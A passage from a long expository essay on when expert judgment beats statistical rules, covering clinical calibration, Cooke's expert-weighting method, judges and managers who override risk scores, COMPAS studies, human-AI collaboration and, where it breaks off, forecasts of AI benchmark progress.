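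Kidd was only one case, and perhaps an unusually hard one to judge. Miller, Spengler and Spengler (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making*, pooled 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians and found that confidence was only weakly related to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.15. If both follow a bell curve, a clinician in the more confident half has a 55 percent chance of also being in the more accurate half. The true relation may be slightly stronger, because small studies with weak or negative results seem to be overrepresented among published studies.

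Experience improves clinicians' accuracy only slightly. Spengler, White and colleagues (2009), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, combined 75 studies of 4,607 clinicians and found that those with more training or practice were more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. They describe this as an increase of almost 13 percent, equivalent to the more experienced clinicians being right 53 times in 100 and the less experienced 47 times. The gain is reliable, and its small size fits with Grove's finding that experience made little difference to how well clinicians did compared with statistical rules.

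### Feedback that hides mistakes

Clinicians gain surprisingly little from years of making judgments, given that people usually learn from their mistakes. Einhorn and Hogarth suggested in 1978 that this happens because people judge their accuracy by the results of the choices they made and have difficulty looking for evidence that would prove them wrong.

Suppose a manager hires 20 of 100 applicants, and 14 of the 20 do well. She concludes that she is right 70 percent of the time. To know whether she has any skill, she would also need to know how the 80 people she rejected would have done. If 56 of them would have done well, that is also 70 percent, and she did no better than if she had chosen at random. *Why don't they learn*, a commentary on hiring, points out that managers often hear nothing about rejected candidates and suggests that they probably assume the rejections were correct. On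 that assumption, this manager would credit herself with 94 correct decisions out of 100. She actually made 38, counting the 14 good hires and the 24 rejected applicants who would have failed. The medical school in Texas found out how its low-ranked applicants would do only because the legislature made it admit some.

Even people who learn every outcome can stay overconfident. Sieck and Arkes had participants use five cues to judge whether prospective jurors favored physician-assisted suicide. In two experiments, neither telling participants the right answers nor showing them how their confidence compared with their accuracy reduced their overconfidence. A stronger version of the confidence comparison did reduce it in a third experiment, so feedback may need to be hard to explain away before it helps.

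### What Kahneman and Klein agreed on

Some experts do seem to learn from experience. In 2009 Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists with opposite reputations, tried to work out which ones. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgment. As a young man in the Israeli army, he had interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no validity, yet he still felt certain. Klein had started by studying commanders of firefighting companies, who made good decisions within moments, and he went on to advise executives about using intuition.

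In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein report that they expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. First, the environment must be regular enough that what the expert can observe reliably relates to what happens next. Second, the expert must have had plenty of practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those relations. Kahneman and Klein adopt the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is just recognition, so a nurse senses that a baby is ill in the same way that anyone notices that a friend looks tired.

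Klein and his colleagues expected fire commanders to compare two possible plans. A commander usually thought of only one, because the fire resembled others he had seen or imagined over more than a decade. He then pictured carrying it out. If he foresaw a problem, he changed the plan, and he considered another only if he could not fix the first.

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that babies were developing dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and listed the signs the nurses had relied on. Some of these signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which the researchers then used to train new staff.

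These cases are impressive, but they don't compare experts with the best formula, as researchers in Meehl's tradition do. Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by their colleagues' opinion and compare them with other people in the same job. A nurse can be much better than a beginner and still worse than a points table that uses her own list of signs. Chess is firmer evidence of skill, since players' ratings come from wins and losses. Masters seem to recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about a decade of serious play to acquire.

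The two conditions also explain much of what is known about whole professions. In 1992 James Shanteau reviewed which kinds of expert perform well. Those who did included livestock judges, grain inspectors, test pilots, accountants and astronomers, while stockbrokers, psychiatrists, admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared in both groups. An auditor, for example, may be good at checking unpaid bills but bad at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are uneven in this way, and that neither they nor the people watching them can easily tell the limits of their skill.

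People can also learn the wrong lesson from practice. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who had hunches about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so his predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease.

Kahneman and Klein similarly argue that rules beat clinicians in Grove's review because most of the tasks had only weak cues, which people struggle to detect and use consistently. They also argue that when a cue is simple and strong, people with enough practice and quick feedback will find it. Libby's loan officers, most of whom did worse than a single financial ratio, may be an exception.

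A hospital can check whether its doctors learn what happened to their patients, but it is much harder to tell in advance whether an environment is regular enough to learn from. Kahneman and Klein sometimes infer that an environment isn't regular enough from the fact that experts have failed there. Used in that way, the regularity condition can explain a failure only after it has happened.

### Rain and pneumonia

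Weather forecasters meet both conditions unusually well. A forecaster who announces a 30 percent chance of rain learns within a day or so whether it rained, and the forecast does not affect the weather. She gets this feedback on every forecast, including those for days she expected to be dry. She is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days when she forecast a 30 percent chance, and likewise for other probabilities. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler published a comparison of American forecasters' probabilities with how often it rained in 1984, and Plous describes the match as almost perfect.

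Plous compares their record with that of physicians who estimated the chance that patients had pneumonia. The physicians were poorly calibrated, and most of their estimates were too high. The estimates came from a study that Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead published in 1981 and later reprinted. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009) describes the same doctors, who were treating real patients at an outpatient clinic, more favorably. The doctors knew which symptoms were more informative than others, and they seemed to take proper account of how common pneumonia was.

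An expert can therefore be badly calibrated and still be useful. Suppose a doctor estimates a 60 percent chance of pneumonia for each patient in a group where 20 percent have it, and a 30 percent chance for each patient in a group where 5 percent have it. Her estimates are far too high, but she correctly ranks the first group as more likely to have pneumonia. Someone could correct her 60 percent to 20 and her 30 percent to 5, but only with a record of her past estimates and the patients' diagnoses.

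Caution might explain some of the overestimation, though a cautious doctor can order an X-ray for an unlikely disease without overstating its probability. The overestimation is also widespread. *Doctors overestimate disease likelihood in common clinical scenarios*, from the limbic, describes a survey in which 553 physicians, nurses and physician assistants in eight US states read four written cases, one of them about pneumonia, and overestimated how likely disease was.

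The contrast between weather forecasters and doctors is good evidence that feedback matters. A doctor who sends a patient home with antibiotics may never learn what the illness was. But the comparison isn't a clean test, because forecasters also work from computer models of the atmosphere. Kahneman and Klein also note that forecasters predict hail less well than rain. Plous adds that expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers, who also get regular feedback, show little or no overconfidence. This makes it less likely that the forecasters' success comes only from their computers.

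### Political forecasts

Experts on politics and economics, by contrast, often make predictions about events years away, in words too vague for anyone to say later whether they were right. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had 284 of them give probabilities for definite outcomes, such as a country's government falling or its economy growing faster, and then waited to see what happened. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

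Tetlock's experts predicted no better than attentive but untrained newspaper readers, and worse than simple extrapolation rules, such as predicting that a recent trend will continue. These rules used only a country's recent figures, so the result matches Meehl's finding for clinicians, although Tetlock's experts had even less chance to learn from their mistakes.

Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task was impossible. They ask readers to imagine the 20th century if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The century would have been very different, but nobody could say how. This explains why experts can't foresee the great turning points, but it doesn't fully explain their results. If nothing about the future were predictable, the extrapolation rules would have failed too. Their success means there were some weak regularities that the experts did not fully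 use.

### Cooke's test for experts

Some decisions depend on quantities that nobody will observe in time, such as how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea. An expert on ice sheets can't have had feedback on that question, and there is no record of similar cases to build a statistical rule from. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for such cases in the late 1980s. Officials have since used it to help assess nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

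The method first tests the experts on other questions, called calibration questions, which come from their own field and whose answers the analyst knows or soon will. When the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) wanted estimates of how food and water make people ill, one calibration question was how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples that inspectors had tested in 2016 contained *Salmonella*, and the answer was 200.

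An expert gives her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles instead of a single number. She thinks the truth has a 5 percent chance of lying below the first, a 50 percent chance for the second, and a 95 percent chance for the third. The range from the first to the third should therefore contain the truth 90 percent of the time. People usually make such ranges too narrow. Plous cites a review of nearly 15,000 judgments in which people gave ranges they were 98 percent sure of, and the ranges contained the right answer 68 percent of the time.

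Suppose an expert answers ten calibration questions and her 90 percent ranges contain only four of the answers. A well-calibrated expert could have such bad luck, but the chance of catching four or fewer is

Σ C(10, *k*) × 0.9^*k* × 0.1^(10 − *k*), for *k* from 0 to 4,

which comes to 0.00015. It would happen once or twice in 10,000 tries. The analyst can reasonably conclude that her ranges are too narrow, without knowing anything about her subject.

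Cooke's own score also takes account of where the answers fall. The three percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true answers. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, measures the mismatch by

2*N* Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ),

where *N* is the number of questions, *s*ᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in interval *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the share that should have. (An interval with no answers in it adds nothing.) The mismatch is zero if the shares agree exactly. The expert's statistical accuracy is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

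An expert could do well on this score by giving ranges so wide that they are useless. Cooke therefore adds a second score, informativeness, which rewards narrow ranges. In the simplest case it equals

Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*g*ᵢ),

where *g*ᵢ is the fraction of the whole range of plausible values that interval *i* takes up. Multiplying the two scores gives the expert's weight.

The table illustrates this with two invented experts. For simplicity, plausible values run from 0 to 100 on every question, and each expert's range has the same width every time.

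| | Cautious expert | Overconfident expert |
|---|---|---|
| Typical percentiles (5th, 50th, 95th) | 30, 50, 70 | 40, 50, 60 |
| True answers in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Mismatch | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Informativeness | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Share of the total weight | 99.5% | 0.5% |

The overconfident expert's ranges are half as wide, which doubles her informativeness, but her statistical accuracy is hundreds of times lower. Cooke designed the scores so that narrow ranges can't make up for poor statistical accuracy. The method also sets a minimum statistical accuracy, below which an expert gets no weight. Analysts often choose the minimum that gives the combined forecast the best score, which usually leaves only one or two panel members with any weight.

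Cooke does not use the Brier score or other scores that grade each forecast separately, because they can miss errors that show up only when the forecasts are taken together. Someone who gives a 50 percent chance of heads for each of 100 coin tosses gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, even though 100 heads would show that he was plainly wrong about the coin.

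With ten questions, the test can detect only large differences between experts. It also treats the questions as independent. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that people who get no feedback between questions should expect to be well calibrated only if they regard the events as independent. If all ten questions concern prices in the same year, a sensible economist who did not foresee a war could miss most of them. The odds of once or twice in 10,000 would then make her look far worse than she is.

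The last step is to combine the experts' forecasts. Cooke does this by averaging the probabilities that they give to each possible value, rather than averaging their percentiles. Suppose one expert is 90 percent sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is equally sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the probabilities keeps both ranges in the combined forecast, whereas averaging the percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts think is very unlikely. In the *Salmonella* question, where the true value was 200, the median of the 48 experts' combined probabilities was close to correct even with equal weights, while the plain average of their median estimates was 533.

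### Whether the weights help

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) combines 49 studies carried out since 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 calibration questions. About three-quarters of the experts had a statistical accuracy below 0.05. If they had all been well calibrated, only about one in 20 would have scored so low. The questions came from the experts' own fields, so expertise in a subject does not guarantee that someone knows how uncertain to be about it. But some experts did much better than others. An earlier draft, *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019), reports that the best expert's statistical accuracy was generally at least 10,000 times the worst's, and that most panels had one or two members with acceptable statistical accuracy.

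Giving more weight to experts who did well on calibration questions will look good if the analyst tests the combined forecast on the same questions that set the weights. The decision analyst Robert Clemen raised this objection in 2008. He left out one calibration question at a time, set the weights from the others, and tested the combined forecast on the omitted question. Performance weights then had no dependable advantage over equal weights.

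Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is unfair to his method. Suppose an expert did well on nine questions and terribly on the tenth. When the analyst leaves out the tenth, the expert's weight rises sharply, and she is then tested only on that question. Later tests left out more questions at a time. With ten questions, an analyst can set the weights from eight and test on the other two, repeat this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight, and average the results.

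In this test, performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If neither were better, the chance of a result this lopsided would be less than one in five million. The method passed the test Clemen had rightly asked for, although the method's inventor helped run it.

Performance weighting beat equal weighting on Cooke's combined score because its narrower ranges outweighed a small loss of statistical accuracy. On the questions left out, the combined forecasts had an average statistical accuracy of 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.50. Someone who mainly wants to avoid true values falling outside the range might reasonably prefer the wider ranges that equal weights give.

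The benefit of performance weighting also depends on having at least one well-calibrated expert. It was much smaller in studies where even the best expert's statistical accuracy, a measure of calibration, was below 0.5. In a study of future antibiotic resistance in Spain, the combined forecast of five experts was poorly calibrated whether they were weighted equally (statistical accuracy of about 0.00001) or by performance (0.00004).

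For people who want only a single best estimate, most of the gain comes from combining the experts' probabilities with equal weights and taking the middle of the result, which requires no testing of experts. Cooke and colleagues compared this method and performance weighting with a plain average of the experts' middle estimates. Typical errors with the plain average were 1.46 times as large as with equal weights and 1.65 times as large as with performance weights. Equal weights therefore reduced error by 32 percent and performance weights by 39 percent, not the 65 percent that Cooke and colleagues report. The comparison also favored performance weights, because it used the same questions that had set them.

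The weights given to experts can be unstable. One study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from every possible group of 13 questions, and eight experts received some weight at least once. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from none of the total to all of it, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests support the method in general but can't validate the weights in any one study.

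Given this instability, the best-scoring expert may just have been lucky. To check, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers to each question within each panel 1,000 times, so that each shuffled "expert" had a mix of real experts' answers. If the differences between experts were only luck, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. If one expert is consistently careful and the others consistently give narrow ranges, shuffling spreads the careful expert's answers across the panel. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average statistical accuracy was higher than in 95 percent of its shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce about two or three such studies. Cooke and colleagues estimate that the differences might still be luck in about a fifth of the panels.

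### From calibration questions to the one that matters

The shuffling shows that some experts are consistently better than others across the calibration questions. The method's main assumption is that the same experts will also be better on the question the panel met to answer, which is much harder to check. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not carry over if something particular to the calibration questions caused the differences between experts.

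Skill at giving well-calibrated probabilities may not fully transfer between tasks. When Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) trained people in this skill, the improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. This evidence is indirect, because they trained ordinary volunteers, while Cooke looks for experts who already have the skill. But evidence that auditors judge unpaid bills well and fraud poorly, and that forecasters predict rain better than hail, suggests that established skills can be just as narrow.

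The usual safeguard is to choose calibration questions that closely resemble the real one. Cooke and colleagues advise analysts to describe an experiment that would settle the question, even if nobody could run it, and then look for similar measurements that are not yet published. Panels often spend more time agreeing on these questions than writing them. Counts of contaminated beef were a sensible choice for the CDC's panel, but an expert who knows how uncertain to be about laboratory tests on meat may still be too sure of how many people fall ill from their drinking water. The people who commission these studies seldom learn the true answers while the studies are still in use, and all 42 of the method's wins were on calibration questions.

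## What happens when experts may overrule a rule

Courts, hospitals and employers that adopt a statistical rule usually let someone overrule it. The best argument for allowing this is Meehl's example of the moviegoer with a broken leg. In Recht's retelling, a table gives a 90 percent chance that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on a Friday, but anyone who knows about the broken leg will put the chance near zero. Adding broken legs to the table would help little, because the next exception will be something else, and most exceptions are too rare for anyone to estimate their rates.

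Meehl accepted all this, but he wanted such hunches checked for accuracy like any other prediction. If a clinician insists that a patient is different from those in the table, we should ask how often that clinician has been right when making the same claim before.

Overruling a rule that makes yes-or-no predictions improves accuracy only if the rule was wrong in more than half of the cases the expert reverses, which is harder to achieve than it looks. Suppose a rule is right about 80 of 100 parolees, and a parole officer reverses ten of its predictions. If she picks the ten at random, she will on average reverse eight correct predictions and two wrong ones, so accuracy falls to 74 percent. To break even, she has to pick ten cases that include five of the rule's errors, two and a half times as many as she would find by chance. A fact as decisive as a broken leg easily meets this standard,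 but a bad feeling about a man's manner may not, even if the officer is just as sure of it.

The count also has to cover many cases, because a single outcome doesn't show whether an override was wise. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who looks at a picture of a patient's skin and correctly judges that melanoma is the most likely diagnosis. The patient turns out to have psoriasis, but the doctor's opinion was still the right one to hold on the evidence.

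### Outcomes that nobody sees

It is hard to count how often experts are right when their decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. If a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether he would have come back to court or committed a crime if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose judges release 100 defendants, and 16 of them get into trouble. A risk score would also have released 100, including 80 of the same people, 12 of whom got into trouble. The judges jailed the other 20, so court records don't show how they would have behaved. The score's total could be anywhere from 12, if all 20 would have behaved well, to 32, if none would have, so it could be lower than the judges' 16 or twice as high.

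Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, got around this in New York City by using the differences between judges. The courts assign cases more or less by chance, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Lenient judges release many people whom strict judges would have jailed, and the outcomes for those people are on record. The researchers therefore took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, had an algorithm choose which of them to jail as well, and compared the outcome with stricter judges' results.

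In one simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the gains were compatible with smaller racial disparities. These results suggest that judges predict poorly without the algorithm. But the algorithm made the decisions in the simulation, so the results don't show what judges would do if they had its predictions and could ignore them.

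### Bail judges who overrode a score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. The data cover 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a recommendation to jail or release and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The tool recommended jail for about 16 percent of defendants. Judges overrode 54 percent of the recommendations to jail and 12 percent of the recommendations to release.

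The report also contained facts that the score left out, such as the defendant's address, a detailed description of the charges and any warning a pretrial officer had added. Judges therefore had many possible broken-leg cues to consider. They generally decided from the report, before a video hearing of less than five minutes, so the researchers could see most of what the judges knew.

A judge may overrule a score just because she wants to release more people, even if she doesn't think the score is wrong about anyone. To account for this, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's decisions with release by score alone at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80 percent with the lowest scores.

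The estimate again relies on chance assignment. Suppose that among defendants with scores below some cutoff, a judge who releases 80 percent sees 14 percent of those released get into trouble, and a judge who releases 90 percent sees 15 percent. If we extend the line, a judge who released everyone below the cutoff would see about 16 percent, which is the failure rate of a court that follows the score. Without this step, the share of judges who did worse than the score could be anything from 0 to 98 percent, depending on whether one assumes the best or the worst about the jailed defendants.

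Angelova and colleagues found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the score, while the other 10 percent, or about six people, did better. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

Those six or so judges had backgrounds and experience similar to their colleagues', except that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the score about as often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they differed in how they used the facts that the score left out. Angelova and colleagues fitted a model to the decisions of each group, using only the facts that went into the score. The successful judges predicted better than the model of their own decisions, so the extra facts must have helped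 them. The other judges predicted worse than the model of their decisions, as most of Goldberg's clinicians had.

The less successful judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warnings from pretrial officers, which predict more. After another defendant was arrested for a serious violent offense while on release, they jailed more low-risk people, with no detectable gain in accuracy. In a survey, they placed more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the successful judges placed more on mental health, drug use and money.

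The study is good evidence that real exceptions exist and that some people can find them. But the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify the six good judges reliably, so a court could not depend on them to choose who may overrule the score.

### A trial in which the judge did better

An experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, had a different result. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) randomized whether a judge saw a risk assessment and its recommendation in each of 1,891 cases. The judge chose between cash bail and release on a signed promise to return. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70 percent of the cases where it was not shown and about 75 percent of those where it was. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong.

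Randomization deals with the missing outcomes neatly. The judge can make two kinds of mistake, which are releasing someone who then gets into trouble and demanding bail from someone who would have behaved. Nobody can count the second kind directly. But suppose that in each group of 100 defendants, *N* would behave if released. Chance assignment makes *N* about the same in both groups. These figures are invented:

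| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then got into trouble | 14 | 14 |
| Released and behaved | 56 | 60 |
| Needless bail | *N* − 56 | *N* − 60 |
| Total mistakes | *N* − 42 | *N* − 46 |

The score prevents four mistakes per 100 cases, whatever *N* is. In the actual trial, the difference was close to zero.

The researchers also asked how the recommendations would have done if the court had always followed them. They could calculate only upper and lower limits, but these were narrow enough to show that the recommendations would have done worse than the judge on missed court dates and new violent crime. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

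This result need not contradict the mid-Atlantic study, because Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and the Wisconsin comparison did not. The Wisconsin tool recommended cash bail in 36 percent of cases, and the judge imposed it in 25 percent. Since most defendants stay out of trouble, a stricter policy leads to more needless bail even if it ranks defendants well, and needless bail was the tool's main weakness. The judge may have been better at telling defendants apart, or may just have had a more sensible cutoff. Either would be a good reason for a court not to follow this tool as it stood.

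### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Employers have the same trouble checking exceptions, because they seldom learn how the applicants they reject would have done. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hired for similar low-skilled service jobs, comparable to data entry or call center work. Each firm introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged managers to use the test but let them hire whom they liked. The firms mainly wanted people who would stay, because the median worker left after 99 days. Among workers who had left, greens had stayed 12 days longer than yellows, and yellows 18 days longer than reds.

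Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired an applicant over one with a higher rating. They divided this count by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made to get an exception rate. Suppose four greens and two yellows apply for two jobs. A manager who hires one of each passes over three greens for a yellow, which makes three exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made eight, the maximum, so the rate is 3/8, or 38 percent. The average rate in the study was 22 percent.

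In data on 445 managers and 91,000 hires, when a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the manager's hires stayed 6 or 7 percent less time. This is the opposite of what we would expect if managers made exceptions mostly because they had information the test missed.

Something other than poor judgment by managers could explain this. The study had no record of job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would seem to have overruled the test. But the result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. Managers might also have chosen faster workers who were likely to leave sooner, but in the six firms that recorded output per hour, there was no sign that exceptions went with higher output.

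Hoffman and colleagues could not observe how long passed-over applicants would have stayed, so they used those whom the firm hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4 percent longer than the yellow did, a difference that could be due to chance. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14 percent longer than the red did. The comparison is imperfect, since passed-over applicants who were eventually hired may have been better than those who never were. It still counts against the managers, because if they had spotted real broken legs, the applicants they hired as exceptions should have stayed longer than the greens they passed over.

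### Lay people and a commercial score

*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) seemed to show that COMPAS, a widely used commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending, was of little use. The study compared COMPAS with 400 people recruited online who had little or no experience of criminal justice. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and predicted who would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62 percent of the time, and COMPAS was right 65 percent of the time. Privacy International's *Study finds algorithm no better than random people at predicting recidivism* gives 67 percent for the participants' pooled answers.

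In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same results. The algorithm was more accurate than individuals, and it took a group of 20 to match it, whereas a judge normally decides alone. Dressel and Farid's study is also stronger evidence against COMPAS than against rules in general, because they found that a formula using only age and number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS, which uses 137 cues.

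The test conditions were unusually favorable to the participants. Each description contained only five facts, most of them useful, and participants learned the right answer after every prediction. Nearly half of the defendants had reoffended, so people who expected a high rate of reoffending were close to correct. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) varied all three conditions with 645 new participants in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. The table gives hit rates for two of their four sets of cases.

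| Outcome | Share rearrested | People, told the answers | People, not told | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any crime | 48% | 64% | 62% | 65% |
| Violent crime | 11% | 83% | 60% | 89% |

The original result held up for crime of any kind, but people did much worse than COMPAS at predicting violent crime, especially when nobody told them the correct answers. They greatly overestimated the risk of rearrest, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare it was. COMPAS was 89 percent accurate, but predicting that nobody would be rearrested would have been just as accurate.

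When the outcome is rare, ranking people by risk is a better test than the hit rate. In two other sets of cases, Lin and colleagues added ten facts to each description, on subjects such as schooling, work and drinking. The extra facts hardly changed hit rates. They helped a statistical model rank people by risk, but helped the participants little or not at all. In one of these sets, 9 percent of the people went back to prison. The half that participants considered riskiest contained 58 percent of those who went back, compared with the 50 percent expected in a random half. The half that an existing risk tool ranked riskiest contained 74 percent, and the half that the researchers' own model ranked riskiest contained 80 percent.

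Lay people can therefore match a score's accuracy when someone has already picked out the few facts that matter and corrects them as they go. Judges rarely have the facts picked out for them, and they seldom get quick feedback, which Kahneman and Klein considered necessary for skill. But the participants weren't judges, so we can't tell from the experiment how much training would have helped.

### People and models together

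Letting people overrule a model does not always combine the strengths of both. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI systems. The combination usually did better than the person alone but worse than the more accurate of the two alone. It tended to beat both when the person was more accurate than the system, and to do worse than the system alone when the system was more accurate.

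Research on courts fits this pattern. *Man and machine*, a review of judges and algorithms from March 2026, describes an experiment in which people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted reoffending better than people who did not, but clearly worse than the algorithm. In another experiment, participants changed their prediction in only 7 percent of cases after seeing the advice. The review found little sign that judges rely too heavily on algorithms. In one study of sentencing, the recommendations' influence shrank over time.

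Doctors also often depart from advice, with mixed results. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in which most departures from treatment guidelines were not justified by how patients respond to treatment. In another study, doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less than other people did, possibly because they knew more. In a 2023 experiment with radiologists, an algorithm's predictions did not raise the share of correct decisions on average unless the radiologists also had background information on the patient. The radiology result suggests a division of labor in which people contribute information the model lacks, though the bail judges had such information and most used it badly.

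People may also follow or reject a recommendation for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. A recommendation to be lenient made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the judges' decisions changed even though the algorithm's predictions had not. Albright's explanation is that judges are blamed less for a mistake when they can point to official advice. If so, how often judges overrule a tool depends partly on who gets the blame, and a court could change that without changing the tool.

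In a newer comparison from the law, the experts had no model to work with. Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*, asked three professional jury consultants to predict from questionnaires which side each of 137 mock jurors would favor in a wrongful dismissal case. The consultants' majority vote was right for 69 percent of the jurors, and the best statistical model was right for 82 percent. The model was trained on data from 273 other people who had given verdicts in the same case. A lawyer preparing for a real trial has no such verdicts unless someone pays for a large mock trial first, so without one the consultants' disadvantage would be smaller.

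### Stale rules and lost practice

Someone also has to notice when a rule has become less accurate because the people it describes have changed. The mid-Atlantic city had built its tool from data on its own defendants and revised it several times. But the tool required in-person interviews, and the city stopped using it when the pandemic stopped the interviews in early 2020, while judges could still make decisions with the information they had left.

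People can sometimes catch a rule's failures in individual cases too. Chouldechova (2022) studied a child-abuse hotline where a software fault made the screening tool show staff some wrong risk scores. Once staff had the tool, their decisions moved closer to its recommendations, but they were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was wrong. Information from the call and their records gave them a way to see that a score made no sense. This is the best case for discretion among these studies, because the staff were correcting a fault that the tool could not detect.

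Following a rule strictly can also prevent people from collecting the evidence needed to update it. If a court jails everyone with the highest score, it will never find out whether such people have become less dangerous. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges released about half of the defendants whom the tool recommended jailing. Those defendants were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or be arrested again than the low-risk defendants whom judges released as recommended, so the tool's ratings still separated higher-risk from lower-risk defendants. The true gap was probably larger, because the judges tended to release the high-risk defendants with shorter criminal records. The overrides made the city's decisions somewhat less accurate, but they also produced the only outcomes that could be used to check the tool's recommendations to jail people.

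Recht fears that people who routinely defer to software will lose their skill. That would weaken the case for discretion, because someone who no longer handles ordinary cases will find it harder to recognize an unusual one. Bail judges seem to be in little danger of this so far, given how freely they disagree with their tools. The danger is probably greater in busier jobs, since research on automation suggests that workload affects how much people rely on automated advice. A court could guard against it by withholding the score in a random share of cases, as in the Wisconsin trial. The judges would keep practicing without help, and the court could see whether their unaided decisions were getting worse.

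## How well specialists have predicted AI systems

Courts and hospitals see enough similar cases each year to find out how good their forecasters are, but the record for AI is much shorter. Since 2021, a few organizations have asked AI specialists and others for definite predictions about AI systems, then compared them with what happened. The questions covered test scores and how much the systems would help their users.

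### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for 169 people. The institute's chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, who had earlier scored the predictions of political experts. Some participants were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. The others were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on other subjects.

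The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored forecasts on the 38 of the 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI results that occurred.

| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
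| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
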